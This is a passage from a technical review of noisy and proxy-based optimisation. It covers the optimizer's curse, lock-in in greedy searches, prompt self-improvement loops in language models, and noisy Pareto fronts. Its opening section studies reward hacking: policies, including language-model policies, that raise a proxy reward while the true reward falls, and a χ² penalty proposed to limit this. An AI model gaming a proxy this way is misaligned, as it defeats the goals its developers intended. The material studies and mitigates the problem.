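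In the traffic example, a few autonomous cars help regulate a road full of human drivers. The true objective is a short total commute, and the proxy is average speed, which tracks commute time as long as the cars drive roughly as people do. The definition places no limit on the proxy's error in situations the base policy never reaches. It also excludes rewards that were never sensible proxies, such as the true reward with its sign reversed.

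Their guarantee is a lower bound on the improvement in true reward, and it depends on how far the new policy departs from the base policy. The argument is short. Measure both rewards in standard deviations from their averages under the base policy. The proxy then equals r times the true reward plus √(1−r²) times a remainder, which has mean 0 and variance 1 and is uncorrelated with the true reward. For each combination of state and action, divide how often the new policy visits it by how often the base policy does, and let χ² (the chi-squared divergence) be the variance of this ratio under the base policy. Changing the policy can shift the average of the remainder by at most √χ². If the proxy rises by P, the rise T in true reward therefore satisfies

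T ≥ (P − √(1−r²) · √χ²)/r

Suppose the proxy's correlation with the true reward is r = 0.8, and optimisation raises the proxy by P = 1.5 standard deviations. If the optimised policy's divergence from the reference policy is √χ² = 2, the true reward must rise by at least 0.375 standard deviations. If the same proxy gain requires √χ² = 3, the lower bound falls to −0.375, so improvement is no longer guaranteed.

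The bound also applies to simple selection. Choosing at random from the top share α of the base policy's outputs gives χ² = 1/α − 1. If the proxy scores are normal, the bound guarantees an improvement for the top tenth only when r is above 0.81, and for the top hundredth only when r is above 0.96. If the error were jointly normal, any positive correlation would be enough to guarantee an improvement. The bound requires a higher correlation because it covers every error compatible with r, including heavy-tailed and dependent errors.

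Laidlaw and colleagues turn the bound into a training method that subtracts a χ² penalty from the proxy reward. In traffic control, pandemic policy, blood glucose regulation and language-model training, the penalised policies could achieve higher true reward than the base policy, while unrestricted optimisation achieved lower true reward. The KL penalty commonly used for language models gives no comparable protection against heavy-tailed reward error. However, the χ² penalty also discourages good solutions that the base policy almost never produces. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* argues that the method optimises against one fixed proxy and gives no strong guarantee over the wider class of correlated proxies.

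### Two searches from 2026

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Janus*, trained a proxy to predict the brightness of green fluorescent protein from its sequence, using variants close to the natural protein. They then froze the proxy and used it to guide a search over a broader range of sequences. As the selected candidates moved away from the training data, their proxy scores rose to about 5.6 while their measured fluorescence fell to about 2.9.

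The optimizer's curse could explain a gap between predicted and measured fluorescence. It does not readily explain why measured fluorescence fell, because selection under independent normal noise of equal variance would still have raised it on average. The fall is consistent with extremal Goodhart, in which the search leaves the region where the proxy was accurate. But Liu and colleagues present the search as an illustration and report no error bars or repeated runs for it.

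The second search was for image transformations, such as crops and colour changes, that make training data more useful. *Semantic Synthesis over Brute-Force Search* (Shrestha, Timofte and Ignatov, 2026) scored each candidate by training an image classifier with it for one epoch (one pass through the data), then retrained the classifier for 20 epochs with each of the top ten candidates from each method. Brute-force search tried 6,000 random combinations of standard operations, while four language-model generators proposed 10 or 270 candidates each. With a ResNet classifier on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, brute force had the highest average one-epoch score of the five methods and the lowest average accuracy after retraining.

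Shrestha and colleagues attribute this to picking the best of thousands of noisy scores. But the methods also drew their candidates from different sources, and the brute-force pool may have been worse. To separate the two explanations, they would have to draw a random subset of the brute-force candidates, as small as a generator's budget, and retrain it without selecting on the one-epoch score. They acknowledge that they did not run this control. The comparison of averages is also uneven, because two of the generators proposed only ten candidates each. Taking their top ten involved no selection, while the brute-force ten were the best of 6,000 and were almost certain to have high scores.

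Noise is probably not the main error here either. Two classifiers, each trained for one epoch, ranked the 6,000 candidates similarly, with a rank correlation of 0.85, so most of the one-epoch score is repeatable. Yet with ResNet, the rank correlation between that score and accuracy after 20 epochs was −0.02 among the 43 retrained candidates. This suggests that the one-epoch score is misspecified, since a transformation that makes images harder can slow early learning and still help later. TrivialAugment, a standard method that applies a random transformation to each image, reached 47 per cent accuracy after one epoch, against 58 per cent with no augmentation. After 20 epochs it reached 80 per cent, against 77. Noise may still have decided the order among the top few brute-force candidates, whose scores were close.

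The failure also depended on the dataset. On SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, the one-epoch score predicted final accuracy well, with a rank correlation of 0.76, and brute force ranked in the middle on both measures. All the retrained accuracies come from a single random seed, so small differences between methods could be due to chance.

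## How noisy comparisons stall a search

Many searches keep one incumbent and replace it only when a new candidate scores higher. Such a search can stop improving for three reasons:

- The candidates differ from the incumbent by less than the noise, so each comparison is close to a coin toss.
- Most candidates are worse than the incumbent, so even a perfect comparison would rarely find an improvement.
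- The incumbent got its high score partly by luck, and better candidates fail to beat that score. This is lock-in.

The progress curve is flat in all three cases, but the remedies differ. More test items help when the differences are small. If most proposals are harmful, the search needs a better source of proposals. Under lock-in, rescoring the incumbent on new items may be enough.

### A lucky incumbent

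Suppose the incumbent prompt has a true accuracy of 0.60 but got 12 of 16 items right, and the search stores that score. A candidate with a true accuracy of 0.70 must get at least 13 right to replace it, which happens about 25 per cent of the time. If the incumbent had scored 9, close to its true accuracy, the candidate would need only 10 and would succeed about 82 per cent of the time.

| Incumbent's stored score | Score needed to replace it | Chance for a better candidate (0.70) | Chance for a worse candidate (0.50) |
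|---|---|---|---|
| 9 of 16 | 10 | 82% | 23% |
| 12 of 16 | 13 | 25% | 1.1% |
| 14 of 16 | 15 | 2.6% | 0.03% |

Choosing the highest-scoring prompt often leaves the search with an incumbent that scored well by luck. A single prompt with a true accuracy of 0.60 scores 12 or more out of 16 about 17 per cent of the time, but the best of four such prompts does so about 52 per cent of the time. The optimizer's curse then affects the next decision too, because new prompts have to beat the overestimated score.

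These figures assume independent errors. Lock-in is weaker if both prompts are tested on the same 16 items. In an extreme case, the candidate correctly answers every item the incumbent does, plus a quarter of those the incumbent misses, which again gives a true accuracy of 0.70. If the incumbent has 12 right answers, the candidate needs only one of the remaining four items to score higher. The chance of that is 1 − 0.75⁴, or 68 per cent, instead of 25 per cent.

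### When an outdated score helps

A high stored score also keeps out bad candidates. In the table, the better candidate is about 4 times as likely as the worse one to replace an incumbent that scored 9, but 23 times as likely to replace one that scored 12. So lock-in slows the search, but the changes the search accepts are more reliable.

Arnold and Beyer analysed this trade-off for a simple evolution strategy in *Local Performance of the (1 + 1)-ES in a Noisy Environment*. Evolution strategies search over lists of numbers by randomly mutating current solutions and selecting among the results. The (1+1) version has one parent and one offspring per generation, and the offspring replaces the parent only if it scores better. If the strategy never rescores the parent, the parent's stored score tends to exceed its true value, and the strategy can stagnate for long periods.

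Yet in Arnold and Beyer's model, this strategy was never worse than one that re-scored the parent every generation, provided each used its best mutation size. Under strong noise it was clearly better, and it needed half as many evaluations. Overvaluing the parent helps because it stops the strategy from accepting small apparent gains, which are often just noise. The overvaluation was still larger than ideal, so Arnold and Beyer suggest that occasional re-scoring may work best. Their model is a quadratic bowl with infinitely many dimensions, and its normally distributed noise shrinks in proportion to the remaining error.

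Overvaluation does more harm when the strategy also uses its success rate to set the size of its mutations. A common rule shrinks the mutations when fewer than a fifth of offspring succeed, assuming that smaller mutations succeed more often. But when the parent is overvalued, very small mutations almost never succeed, because they cannot make up for the parent's lucky score. The rule then shrinks the mutations further, and the search stalls. In one 40-dimensional run by Arnold and Beyer, only two steps after the 500th improved the true value.

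### The residual distance under constant noise

A search can also stall when no scores are outdated. In *The Steady State Behavior of (µ/µI, λ)-ES on Ellipsoidal Fitness Models*, Beyer and Arnold (2003) studied a strategy that discards its parents every generation. It creates λ offspring around a central point, then averages the μ offspring with the best scores to get the next central point.

Let the true error be f(R), where R is the distance from the optimum. The noise has a constant standard deviation σ, and the search space has N dimensions. The constant c is the expected average of the best μ out of λ standard normal draws. Beyer and Arnold show that the strategy can approach the optimum only while

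R · |f′(R)| ≥ σN/(2μc)

The left side measures how much the true error varies around the central point. In a quadratic bowl, f(R) = R² and the left side is 2R², which shrinks as the search approaches the optimum, while the noise stays the same. Progress stops on average when the two sides are equal, at a residual distance of

R∞ = √(σN/(4μc))

For f(R) = βR^α, the general formula is R∞ = (σN/(2α|β|μc))^(1/α).

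With 30 dimensions, a noise standard deviation of 1 and 60 offspring, averaging the best 20 gives c ≈ 1.08 and a residual error R² of about 0.35, compared with c ≈ 2.32 and an R² of about 3.2 when only the single best is kept. Averaging half the offspring would bring the strategy closest to the optimum, but Beyer and Arnold recommend averaging about 30 per cent as a compromise between accuracy and speed.

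Averaging r evaluations also reduces the residual error, but slowly. It divides the noise variance by r, as *Analysis of Different Types of Regret in Continuous Noisy Optimization* (2016) notes. In the quadratic bowl, the residual error is proportional to the standard deviation of the noise, so halving the error takes four times as many evaluations per offspring, and halving the distance to the optimum takes sixteen times as many.

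The formula assumes normal noise of constant strength, many dimensions, and small mutations that are equally likely in every direction. Beyer and Arnold extend the result for the residual error to stretched bowls by assuming that every principal direction contributes equally to the error. They don't prove this extension rigorously, but it agreed well with simulations in 30 and 100 dimensions. The simulations disagreed with it when the strategy kept nearly all its offspring, because selection was then almost random and the mutations kept growing. On a strongly stretched bowl, one method of controlling the mutation size shrank the mutations too early, and the search stopped with an error well above the predicted residual.

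A noisy search can converge without residual error if the noise fades near the optimum. Cauwet (2014) proves in *Noisy Optimization* that evaluating each candidate a fixed number of times can be enough if the noise variance is at most the true error raised to a power z, with z sufficiently above 2. In simulations with z = 2.1, 12 evaluations per candidate gave the best median result, but a few runs diverged, and 20 gave the best average.

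Cauwet's example of fading noise is a policy whose success rate approaches 100 per cent. But when each trial either succeeds or fails, the variance near the optimum is about equal to the failure rate, which corresponds to z = 1. The noise in an accuracy score therefore fades too slowly for this theorem to apply.

### A model that rewrites its own instructions

In *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, Hu and Tang (2026) examined all three causes of a plateau in language models that rewrite their own instructions. In each generation, the loop gives the model its current instruction and four of its mistakes, and the model writes four new versions. The loop scores these on a selection set and keeps the best one if it scores higher than the current instruction, a rule called greedy acceptance. It runs for 20 generations with the same selection set. Hu and Tang measured true performance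 on 600 held-out items.

The experiments used small Qwen models on three tasks: classifying the type of answer a question seeks (TREC), classifying what a bank customer wants (Banking77), and solving school mathematics problems (GSM8K). Given the disagreement rates between old and new instructions, a measured gain has a standard error of about 4 to 11 percentage points with 16 items, and 1 to 3 points with 256.

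In separate runs, Hu and Tang scored every candidate on the held-out items. The first rewrite of a one-sentence instruction often helped on TREC, but across the settings only 4 to 39 per cent of later rewrites improved on their incumbent. For the model with 1.5 billion parameters on TREC, later rewrites lowered accuracy by 13.5 points on average, so most proposals were clearly harmful. For the 7-billion model on Banking77, by contrast, the average loss was 0.2 points, and the true effects of competing rewrites had a standard deviation of only 0.6 points, which is far too small to detect with 16 items.

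Noisy comparisons can make a search decline as well as stall when the proposals are harmful. Suppose the loop tests four rewrites on 16 new items each generation, and every rewrite is 5 points worse than the incumbent. If each measured gain has a standard error of 8 points, and half its variance comes from error shared by all four rewrites, the loop accepts a rewrite in about 54 per cent of generations. It then loses 2.7 points per generation on average, even though every accepted rewrite scored higher than the incumbent. With 256 items, it accepts a rewrite in only about 2 per cent of generations.

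### Smaller selection sets and earlier plateaus

Hu and Tang then ran a study with pre-registered hypotheses and eight random seeds per setting. They drew the examples of mistakes from a separate pool, so the size of the selection set affected only the scoring. The table gives results for greedy acceptance. The gap is the final selection score minus held-out accuracy, and the gain is the change in held-out accuracy since the start.

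| Model and task | Gap, 16 items | Gap, 256 items | Gain, 16 items | Gain, 256 items | Changes accepted in eight runs, 16 / 256 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, TREC | 17.3 | 1.4 | 13.7 | 24.2 | 22 / 46 |
| 7B, TREC | 16.6 | 1.3 | 14.0 | 20.4 | 19 / 54 |
| 1.5B, Banking77 | 13.2 | 2.7 | −0.6 | −0.5 | 12 / 21 |
| 1.5B, GSM8K | 19.6 | 4.9 | 1.5 | 3.1 | 16 / 29 |

The final selection scores therefore exceeded held-out accuracy by 13 to 20 points with 16 items and by 1 to 5 points with 256 items. The reduction in this gap was statistically significant in every setting except Banking77, where it narrowly missed significance.

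On TREC, the 16-item loops stopped improving too early. The same models scored 6 to 10 points higher with a larger selection set, though this took sixteen times as much evaluation. On GSM8K, the difference of 1.6 points had a standard error of 2.2, so it could easily be chance. Better measurement could add little on GSM8K or on Banking77, where the loops found few real improvements with a selection set of any size.

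The 16-item loops also accepted fewer changes. Lock-in would cause this, but so would coarse scores. With 16 items, the smallest measurable gain is one item, or 6.25 points, and greedy acceptance rejects ties.

### Evidence for lock-in

With 16 items, the incumbent's selection score became steadily more inflated. Measured relative to the starting instruction, the inflation averaged 7.6 points in generations 1 to 3 and 13.6 points in generations 11 to 20. With 256 items, it ended at 1.7 points.

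If this inflation acts as a barrier, later changes should overstate their gains by less, because the loop subtracts the incumbent's inflated score from the candidate's. Hu and Tang found this pattern. With 16 items, changes accepted in the first generation overstated the true gain by 9.1 points on average, almost exactly what their model of fresh selection sets predicted. Changes accepted against an incumbent that had already won a selection overstated it by 5.2 points, while the model predicted 9.7.

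This is consistent with lock-in but does not show that lock-in was the cause. Later candidates may share an unknown amount of the incumbent's error. It is also unclear whether the barrier blocked useful changes. In the runs that scored every candidate, which used 256 selection items, 16 per cent of late candidates had a positive held-out effect, but only 1.7 per cent beat the incumbent's selection score. Most of the apparent improvements were smaller than 1.8 points, about one standard error of the held-out measurement, so they may not have been real.

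Drawing a new selection set each generation and rescoring both the incumbent and the challenger directly removes the lucky error kept in the incumbent's score. Hu and Tang tried this in one setting with three seeds, and the final gain did not rise. That is weak evidence against lock-in, partly because so few runs could miss a moderate effect. Arnold and Beyer also found that an overvalued parent protects against harmful changes. New selection sets remove that protection, so their benefit and harm may have cancelled out.

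### Stricter acceptance rules

Requiring stronger evidence before each change seems like a remedy, and the shrinkage formula shows how strong that evidence should be. Suppose rewrites lower accuracy by 5 points on average, their true effects have a standard deviation of 5 points, and the standard error is 8 points. With independent errors, a rewrite has a positive expected effect only if its measured gain exceeds 5 × 8²/5² = 12.8 points. Using 256 items reduces the standard error to 2 points and the threshold to 0.8 points.

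Hu and Tang tested a rule of this kind, using pilot runs to estimate the mean and spread of the effects. Over whole runs with 16 items, it ended 2.1 points below greedy acceptance, with a standard error of 1.1. Another rule chose a candidate on half the selection set and accepted it only if it also beat the incumbent on the other half. It ended 1.6 points below greedy acceptance, with a standard error of 1.2. Neither rule showed a benefit, though the pooled differences were not statistically significant.

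On TREC, searches that used a conventional significance test ended 7 points below greedy acceptance for the smaller model and 12 points below for the larger one. To pass the test at the 5 per cent level, a candidate that gets right every item the incumbent does must also get at least five more right. With 16 items, that is an apparent gain of 31 points. The eight runs of the smaller model accepted only two changes in total.

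The stricter rules improved isolated decisions on fresh data, mainly by accepting fewer changes. But a rule that blocks a harmful change can also block a useful one that later generations would have built on. When the selection set is reused, the incumbent's inflated score already makes greedy acceptance stricter than it looks.

### Reported and real gains

A newer model, Qwen3.5-4B, gained 37 to 39 points on TREC whatever the size of the selection set. Nearly all of this came from the first rewrite, which left little room for further improvement. When Hu and Tang restarted the loop from a competent instruction, only 5 per cent of TREC rewrites improved on that instruction. On Banking77, 45 per cent did, but only 5 per cent did so by more than 2 points. In the four runs planned for each task, the 16-item loops showed gains of 12.5 points on TREC and 14.1 on Banking77, while held-out accuracy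 changed by −2.2 and 0.0 points respectively.

Hu and Tang also tested GEPA, a prompt optimiser in which a language model analyses failures and revises the instruction. GEPA returns the version with the best validation score. After 1,000 evaluations on TREC with 16 validation items, the gain measured by that score was 38.8 points, but the real gain was 19.2. GEPA's published results come from separate test sets, so this criticism doesn't apply to them.

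The real gain on TREC was also about 19 points with 256 validation items. At that budget, the larger set allowed only three candidates, so the smaller set may have made up for its noise by letting the search test more of them. Extending the runs to 2,250 evaluations did not change this result. Noise did more harm in MIPROv2, an optimiser that chooses from a fixed pool of proposed instructions. It gained 11.4 points on TREC with 256 validation items and 5.8 with 16.

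A small audit set corrects the reported gain on average, but it does not restart a stalled search. In 151 runs with 16 selection items, across all the acceptance rules, the reported gain exceeded the true gain by 10.8 points on average, with a root-mean-square error of 15.5. Hu and Tang re-estimated the gain by scoring the starting instruction and the incumbent after 19 generations on 64 items the search had not used. This took 128 evaluations, a tenth of the search's nominal budget, and removed the average bias. The root-mean-square error fell to 5.7 points, but the average true gain was only 6.2, so one audit is often too imprecise to show whether a particular run made progress.

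### Repeated runs

Some of the noise comes from randomness in the model's outputs. McAndrews (2026), in *Feedback Over Form*, ran an evolutionary search over small-model pipelines that write code, execute it and repair errors. The search scored each pipeline once per generation on 25 problems, so one lucky answer raised its score by 4 percentage points. Each generation used different problems. This limits lock-in, but a lucky run can still determine which pipelines survive.

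McAndrews then compared single runs on a full set of 164 problems with averages over five runs. The best evolved pipeline solved 106 problems in the single run but averaged 98.2 over five. Across four configurations, the averages were 5 to 7 per cent lower than the single-run scores, a drop of about 3 to 5 percentage points in accuracy. But the score of a plain model that the evolutionary search had not selected also fell, from 82 to 76.6, so the comparison does not show how much of the drop came from selection.

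McAndrews recommends averaging three to five runs per pipeline during the search, or making the model's outputs deterministic. Neither would remove the error that comes from which 25 problems were chosen.

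## How noise distorts an apparent Pareto front

Noise can put two solutions in the wrong order on a single objective, and with two objectives it can also make one solution appear to dominate another when neither does. Suppose solution A has true values of 0.60 and 0.40 on two objectives and solution B has 0.50 and 0.50, where higher is better. Neither dominates the other, so both belong on the Pareto front. Now suppose someone measures each value once, with independent normal noise of standard deviation 0.10.

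Suppose solution A is better than solution B by 0.10 on one objective and worse by 0.10 on the other, and each measurement has independent, normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 0.10. The measured difference on each objective then has a standard deviation of √2 × 0.10 = 0.141, so noise reverses the order on that objective with probability 0.24. If noise reverses exactly one of the two orders, one solution appears to dominate the other and the dominated one wrongly drops off the apparent front. This happens with probability 2 × 0.24 × 0.76 = 0.36. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.02 instead, the probability falls to 0.0004.

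Noise in just one objective can make a prompt falsely appear to dominate another. In the opening example, one prompt had a true accuracy of 80 per cent and used 900 tokens, while another had 72 per cent and used 500. The token counts are exact, so the longer prompt can never appear to dominate the shorter one. But the shorter prompt appears to dominate whenever its measured accuracy is equal or higher, since it uses fewer tokens. This happens about 37 per cent of the time if the search tests each prompt on its own 16 items, and about 2 per cent of the time with 256 items each.

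Noise can also put a dominated solution on the front, as it did with prompt C in the same example. If A is truly better than a third solution by 0.10 on both objectives, noise of 0.10 hides A's dominance in 42 per cent of measurements.

### How many trade-offs survive

Suppose 100 solutions lie on a true front, but the noise is so large that it alone decides their measured order, and the two measured objectives are independent. Sort the solutions from best to worst on the first objective. The kth solution in the list is nondominated only if its value on the second objective is the highest among the first k. Since the second value has nothing to do with the sorting, the chance of this is 1/k. The expected number of nondominated solutions is therefore

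1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/100 ≈ 5.2

Díaz and Golin (2018) note in *Smoothed Analysis of the Expected Number of Maximal Points in Two Dimensions* that the same sum applies to any two independent distributions. A true front of 100 trade-offs can therefore appear to contain only five. With 1,000 solutions, the expected number is only 7.5. A third independent objective would raise the expected number for 100 solutions to about 14.

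This is a limiting case, because real noise rarely erases the true positions completely. In a less extreme case, 100 solutions lie at equal intervals on a straight front from (0, 1) to (1, 0), and each is measured once with independent normal noise.

| Standard deviation of the noise | Average number on the apparent front |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100 |
| 0.02 | about 40 |
| 0.10 | about 14 |
| Large enough to swamp the true positions | 5.2 |

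Noise of 0.02 was harmless for A and B, which were 0.10 apart. Here neighbours are only 0.01 apart, and in 46 per cent of cases noise makes one neighbour appear to dominate the other. Losing a solution with such a close neighbour does little harm. In the limiting case, however, only a few randomly placed solutions survive, and they leave wide gaps. Five such solutions cover on average only about 72 per cent of the true hypervolume, measured from (0, 0).

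The formula also assumes that the errors in the two scores are independent. If a lucky draw of test items raises both scores, fewer solutions stay on the apparent front. When the noise is much larger than the true differences between solutions, only one stays if the errors are perfectly correlated, and all 100 stay if they are perfectly opposed.

When most solutions are truly dominated, noise can enlarge the apparent front. Díaz and Golin draw n points uniformly from one region and add to each an error drawn uniformly from a second region. If the points fill a square aligned with the axes, the expected number of nondominated points grows like ln n without error. Error drawn from a disc raises this number, reaching the order of √n once n is large enough, so most points on the enlarged front must be truly dominated. Noise can also shrink the front. If the points fill a disc, the number grows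 like √n without error but only like n^(2/7) when the error disc is as large as the original. Because the effect depends on the shapes of both distributions, the size of an apparent front is weak evidence of how many real trade-offs exist.

### Why the survivors look too good

The solution at each end of an apparent front has the highest measured value on one objective, so the optimizer's curse applies directly to that value. If 100 solutions are truly identical and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.10, the highest measured value on the first objective is about 0.25 too high on average. The same solution's value on the second objective has an average error of zero, because the solution wasn't selected for that value. The reverse is true at the other end, and solutions in between tend to have moderate positive errors on both objectives. The front therefore appears to show trade-offs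 between solutions that are actually identical.

The hypervolume of an apparent front is also too high on average, as long as the errors are unbiased and independent. If one measured value of one solution rises while all other values stay fixed, each small increase adds a strip to the dominated region. Other solutions cover less of each new strip as this solution overtakes them on that objective, so successive strips never get shorter. Hypervolume is therefore a convex function of each measured value, and its average over unbiased noise is at least its value at the true point. Applying this to one value at a time extends the result to noise in all of them. For A and B with noise of 0.10 and a reference point of (0, 0), the true hypervolume is 0.290, while the measured hypervolume averages 0.308.

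Picking one solution from the front selects on error a second time. In the example with 100 identical solutions, members of the apparent front have measured values about 0.13 too high on each objective. If someone picks the member with the highest average of the two values, that average is about 0.18 too high. Picking a "knee", a point where the front bends sharply and seems to offer an unusually good compromise, carries the same risk, because a lucky error can make a point stand out.

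Drawing the front as a single line hides the uncertainty about where it lies. *Stochastic Multi-objective Optimization on a Budget* (Pandita, Bilionis et al., 2017) instead uses a surrogate model to estimate the probability that some design can attain each combination of objective values. The front then becomes a band that is wider where the measurements leave its position more uncertain.

### Fronts made of outliers in quantum control

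Shir, Roslund and colleagues (2011), in *Quantum Control Experiments as a Testbed for Evolutionary Multi-Objective Algorithms*, found apparent Pareto fronts in searches for laser pulses that control molecules. A pulse has 80 adjustable phase settings, and the equipment sets each one slightly wrong. These errors pass through the physics to the scores, so the noise in the scores need not be normal or average out to zero. The main algorithm, MO-CMA-ES, is an evolution strategy, so the fronts come from many rounds of selection rather than a single measurement of a fixed set. By default, it never rescores the parents it keeps.

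In one simulation, Shir and colleagues tried to align molecules with the laser while keeping the pulse's intensity low. They took solutions from the search's final front and evaluated each one 100 times at the same noise level. Each solution produced an elliptical cloud of scores, and the points on the perceived front were the favourable outliers of these clouds. Re-evaluating the solutions typically failed to reproduce the front, including in runs with higher noise. Some of the solutions still improved parts of the best known front when evaluated without noise.

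In a simpler test problem, the perceived front closely matched the true one, but noise-free evaluation showed that the solutions behind it formed just a few clusters. Noise spread each cluster's scores widely enough to fill in the front around it. With 10 settings and a noise variance of 0.01, noise makes a solution's score worse by 0.10 on average in this problem, but the front still looked good because the search kept only the lucky evaluations.

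Shir and colleagues also compared perceived and noise-free hypervolumes on a simulated diffraction grating, averaging over 30 runs. The figures below are for MO-CMA-ES. The true front has a hypervolume of 0.475.

| Settings | Noise variance | Perceived hypervolume | Noise-free hypervolume |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.001 | 0.474 | 0.474 |
| 10 | 0.05 | 0.472 | 0.447 |
| 80 | 0.001 | 0.276 | 0.271 |
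| 80 | 0.05 | 0.226 | 0.195 |

The perceived hypervolume in the last row is 16 per cent too high. Under the same conditions, the overstatement for another algorithm, SMS-EMOA, was 8 per cent. Both errors are larger for anyone who has to use the solutions under the same noise, because that noise lowers a good solution's average score by about 5 per cent on each objective.

Shir and colleagues saw the same effect in the laboratory when they searched for pulses that ionise nitromethane at low intensity. The perceived front dominated that of an unshaped pulse. When they measured the solutions again, the average results were no better overall than those of the unshaped pulse. An attractive knee on the front was an outlier. Earlier experiments had found real solutions in that area, but the outlier had dominated them and helped push them out of the search.

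In a second experiment, which measured free electrons with more stable equipment, the default algorithm's front again failed to reproduce. When the algorithm rescored the parents every 10 generations, the front was reproducible and its hypervolume was 24.5 per cent above that of the unshaped pulse. The hypervolume fell sharply at the generation 30 rescoring, which suggests that lucky outliers had been inflating it. SMS-EMOA gave a reproducible front without rescoring, but improved the hypervolume by only 3 per cent. The published fronts come from single runs, and occasional rescoring had no clear advantage in the alignment simulations.

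### Learning to predict the overestimate

If the overestimate follows a pattern, a search could learn the pattern and subtract it. Cattelani and Fortino tried this in *Dual-stage optimizer for systematic overestimation adjustment applied to multi-objective genetic algorithms* (2024), where the task was to find biomarkers. These were small sets of genes whose activity identifies a cancer's subtype or predicts survival. The objectives were high predictive performance and a small number of genes. The gene count is exact, but performance is estimated by cross-validation on a limited number of patients. Without correction, the performance estimate was too high by about 0.1 to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the excess grew with the number of genes.

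Their method, DOSA-MO, has three steps:

- It runs a multi-objective search on part of the training data and tests the resulting gene sets on the part left out, repeating this for each part. The overestimate is the search's own estimate minus the result on the left-out patients.
- It trains a regression model to predict that overestimate from the original estimate, the estimate's standard deviation and the number of genes.
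- It runs the search again on all the training data, subtracting the predicted overestimate from every score before selection.

In the preprint, Cattelani and Fortino (2023) limit total computation to about twice that of an ordinary search by using smaller populations and fewer generations in the first step.

Cattelani and Fortino compared five regression models with the uncorrected search in eight setups, which differed in dataset, objectives, classifier and type of validation. They used 1,081 breast cancer samples and up to 924 kidney samples from The Cancer Genome Atlas, a public collection. For external validation, they used 2,969 breast cancer samples from SCAN-B, a Swedish dataset.

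They needed an error measure for a whole front, so they defined two. The multi-objective performance error is the absolute difference between the hypervolume the search expects and a "cross hypervolume", which accounts for how the solutions perform on new data. Errors in opposite directions can cancel out in this measure. The Pareto delta prevents that by adding up absolute errors:

P_Δ = (1/m) Σⱼ Σᵢ |xᵢⱼ − x′ᵢⱼ| · ∂H/∂xᵢⱼ

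Here m is the number of objectives, xᵢⱼ is the expected value of solution i on objective j, x′ᵢⱼ is its value on new data, and H is the expected hypervolume. The derivative gives more weight to errors that affect the hypervolume more.

Models based on decision trees reduced the errors most, and their Pareto delta was lower than the uncorrected search's in every setup. But they did not significantly improve the cross hypervolume, the study's measure of solution quality. Support vector regression did better on that measure, as did a model that subtracted the same weighted median of past overestimates from every score. Each beat the uncorrected search in seven of the eight setups.

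The constant correction's success is puzzling, because subtracting the same amount from every solution's score on an objective cannot change which solutions dominate which, and the preprint describes constant corrections as too weak to improve selection. The cross hypervolume accounts for the gap between expected and measured performance, so part of the gain may come from more accurate estimates rather than better gene sets. The result could also be due to chance. If the correction had no effect and the setups were independent, it would win in at least seven of the eight about 3.5 per cent of the time, but the setups share the same few datasets. The evidence is therefore stronger for better estimates than for better solutions.

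Cattelani and Fortino also describe a "moving target" problem. The regression learns from gene sets that an uncorrected search found, but the correction steers the second search towards different ones, where the regression's predictions may be less accurate. It also learns only from patients in the original dataset, so it can't predict errors that arise because another hospital's patients or measurements differ. They call for tests on other cancers, types of data and optimisation algorithms, and on problems outside biomarker discovery.

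## When noisy search loses diversity, and when it does not

A multi-objective search uses its apparent front to decide what to test next, so errors in the front affect later steps as well as the final result. If one design's lucky score makes a real trade-off look dominated, the search may stop testing designs that offer that trade-off. If it also keeps testing variations on the lucky design, it ends up with mostly similar solutions. Whether this happens depends on the algorithm, the kind of noise and whether the algorithm stores its scores or remeasures them.

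### How a lucky point attracts more tests

Expected hypervolume improvement (EHVI), the acquisition function from the opening section, assumes the current front is known. Daulton and colleagues point out that EHVI is the best way to choose a single further test only if the measurements are noise-free.

Suppose design A truly scores 0.60 and 0.40 on two objectives, but a lucky measurement puts its second score at 0.53. An untested design, B, would score 0.50 on both. For simplicity, suppose also that the first objective has no noise and that the surrogate predicts B's scores exactly. With a reference point of (0, 0), B would add 0.50 × (0.50 − 0.40) = 0.050 to the true hypervolume, but it appears to add nothing because A's measured scores dominate it.

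Suppose the surrogate gives equal probability to 0.38, 0.46 and 0.54 as A's true second score. A near-copy of A would score almost the same as A, so testing it would be almost useless. But EHVI compares the copy's possible scores with A's measured score of 0.53, and one of them, 0.54, is higher. The search therefore tests the near-copy instead of B.

| Value used for A's second score | Expected gain from B | Expected gain from a near-copy of A |
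|---|---|---|
| The measurement, 0.53 | 0 | 0.002 |
| The surrogate's average prediction, 0.46 | 0.020 | 0.016 |
| 0.38, 0.46 or 0.54, always the same for A and its copy | 0.027 | 0 |

Using the surrogate's average prediction (its posterior mean) makes B worth testing again, but the near-copy of A still looks almost as good. This is because the calculation treats A's score as certain and the copy's as uncertain, although the two scores are nearly identical.

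Daulton and colleagues found clumped fronts in an experiment on the Branin-Currin problem, which involves minimising two standard test functions of two inputs. They added normal noise with a standard deviation of 5 per cent of each objective's range, five times the level in earlier studies of such methods. EHVI used its tests to pursue apparent improvements caused by noise, and found a clumped front with little diversity. Plugging in posterior means also produced clusters.

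### Averaging over plausible fronts

Their remedy is noisy expected hypervolume improvement (NEHVI), which corresponds to the last row of the table. It works as follows:

1. Fit the surrogate to all the noisy measurements.
2. Draw one plausible set of true scores for all the designs tested so far.
3. Compute the Pareto front of that set.
4. Draw scores for a candidate that are consistent with the same set, and calculate how much hypervolume the candidate would add to that front.
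5. Repeat this for many sets (128 in the experiments) and average the results.

The search then tests the candidate with the highest average. In symbols,

NEHVI(x) ≈ (1/N) Σₜ HVI(fₜ(x) | Pₜ)

where N is the number of sampled sets, fₜ(x) is the candidate's score in sample t, Pₜ is the front in that sample, and HVI is the added hypervolume.

In the example, B adds 0.060, 0.020 or 0, depending on A's sampled score, for an average of 0.027. The near-copy adds nothing in any sample, because it always has the same score as A. The lucky measurement still lowers B's estimated contribution, since the true value is 0.050. Without noise, every sample gives the same front, so NEHVI equals EHVI.

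For the same reason, NEHVI assigns no value to retesting the same design. A repeat cannot add hypervolume, even though it might show that noise had inflated the first score. NEHVI can therefore prevent clumping without checking which tested designs really belong on the front.

NEHVI also takes more computation because it computes a front for every sample. Daulton and colleagues reduce the computation by drawing the samples once per step and reusing their fronts for all candidates. On Branin-Currin, choosing a design took about 6 seconds on a graphics processor, compared with 0.7 seconds for EHVI. The difference hardly matters if each test is a crash simulation that can take over 20 hours.

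### Results on benchmarks

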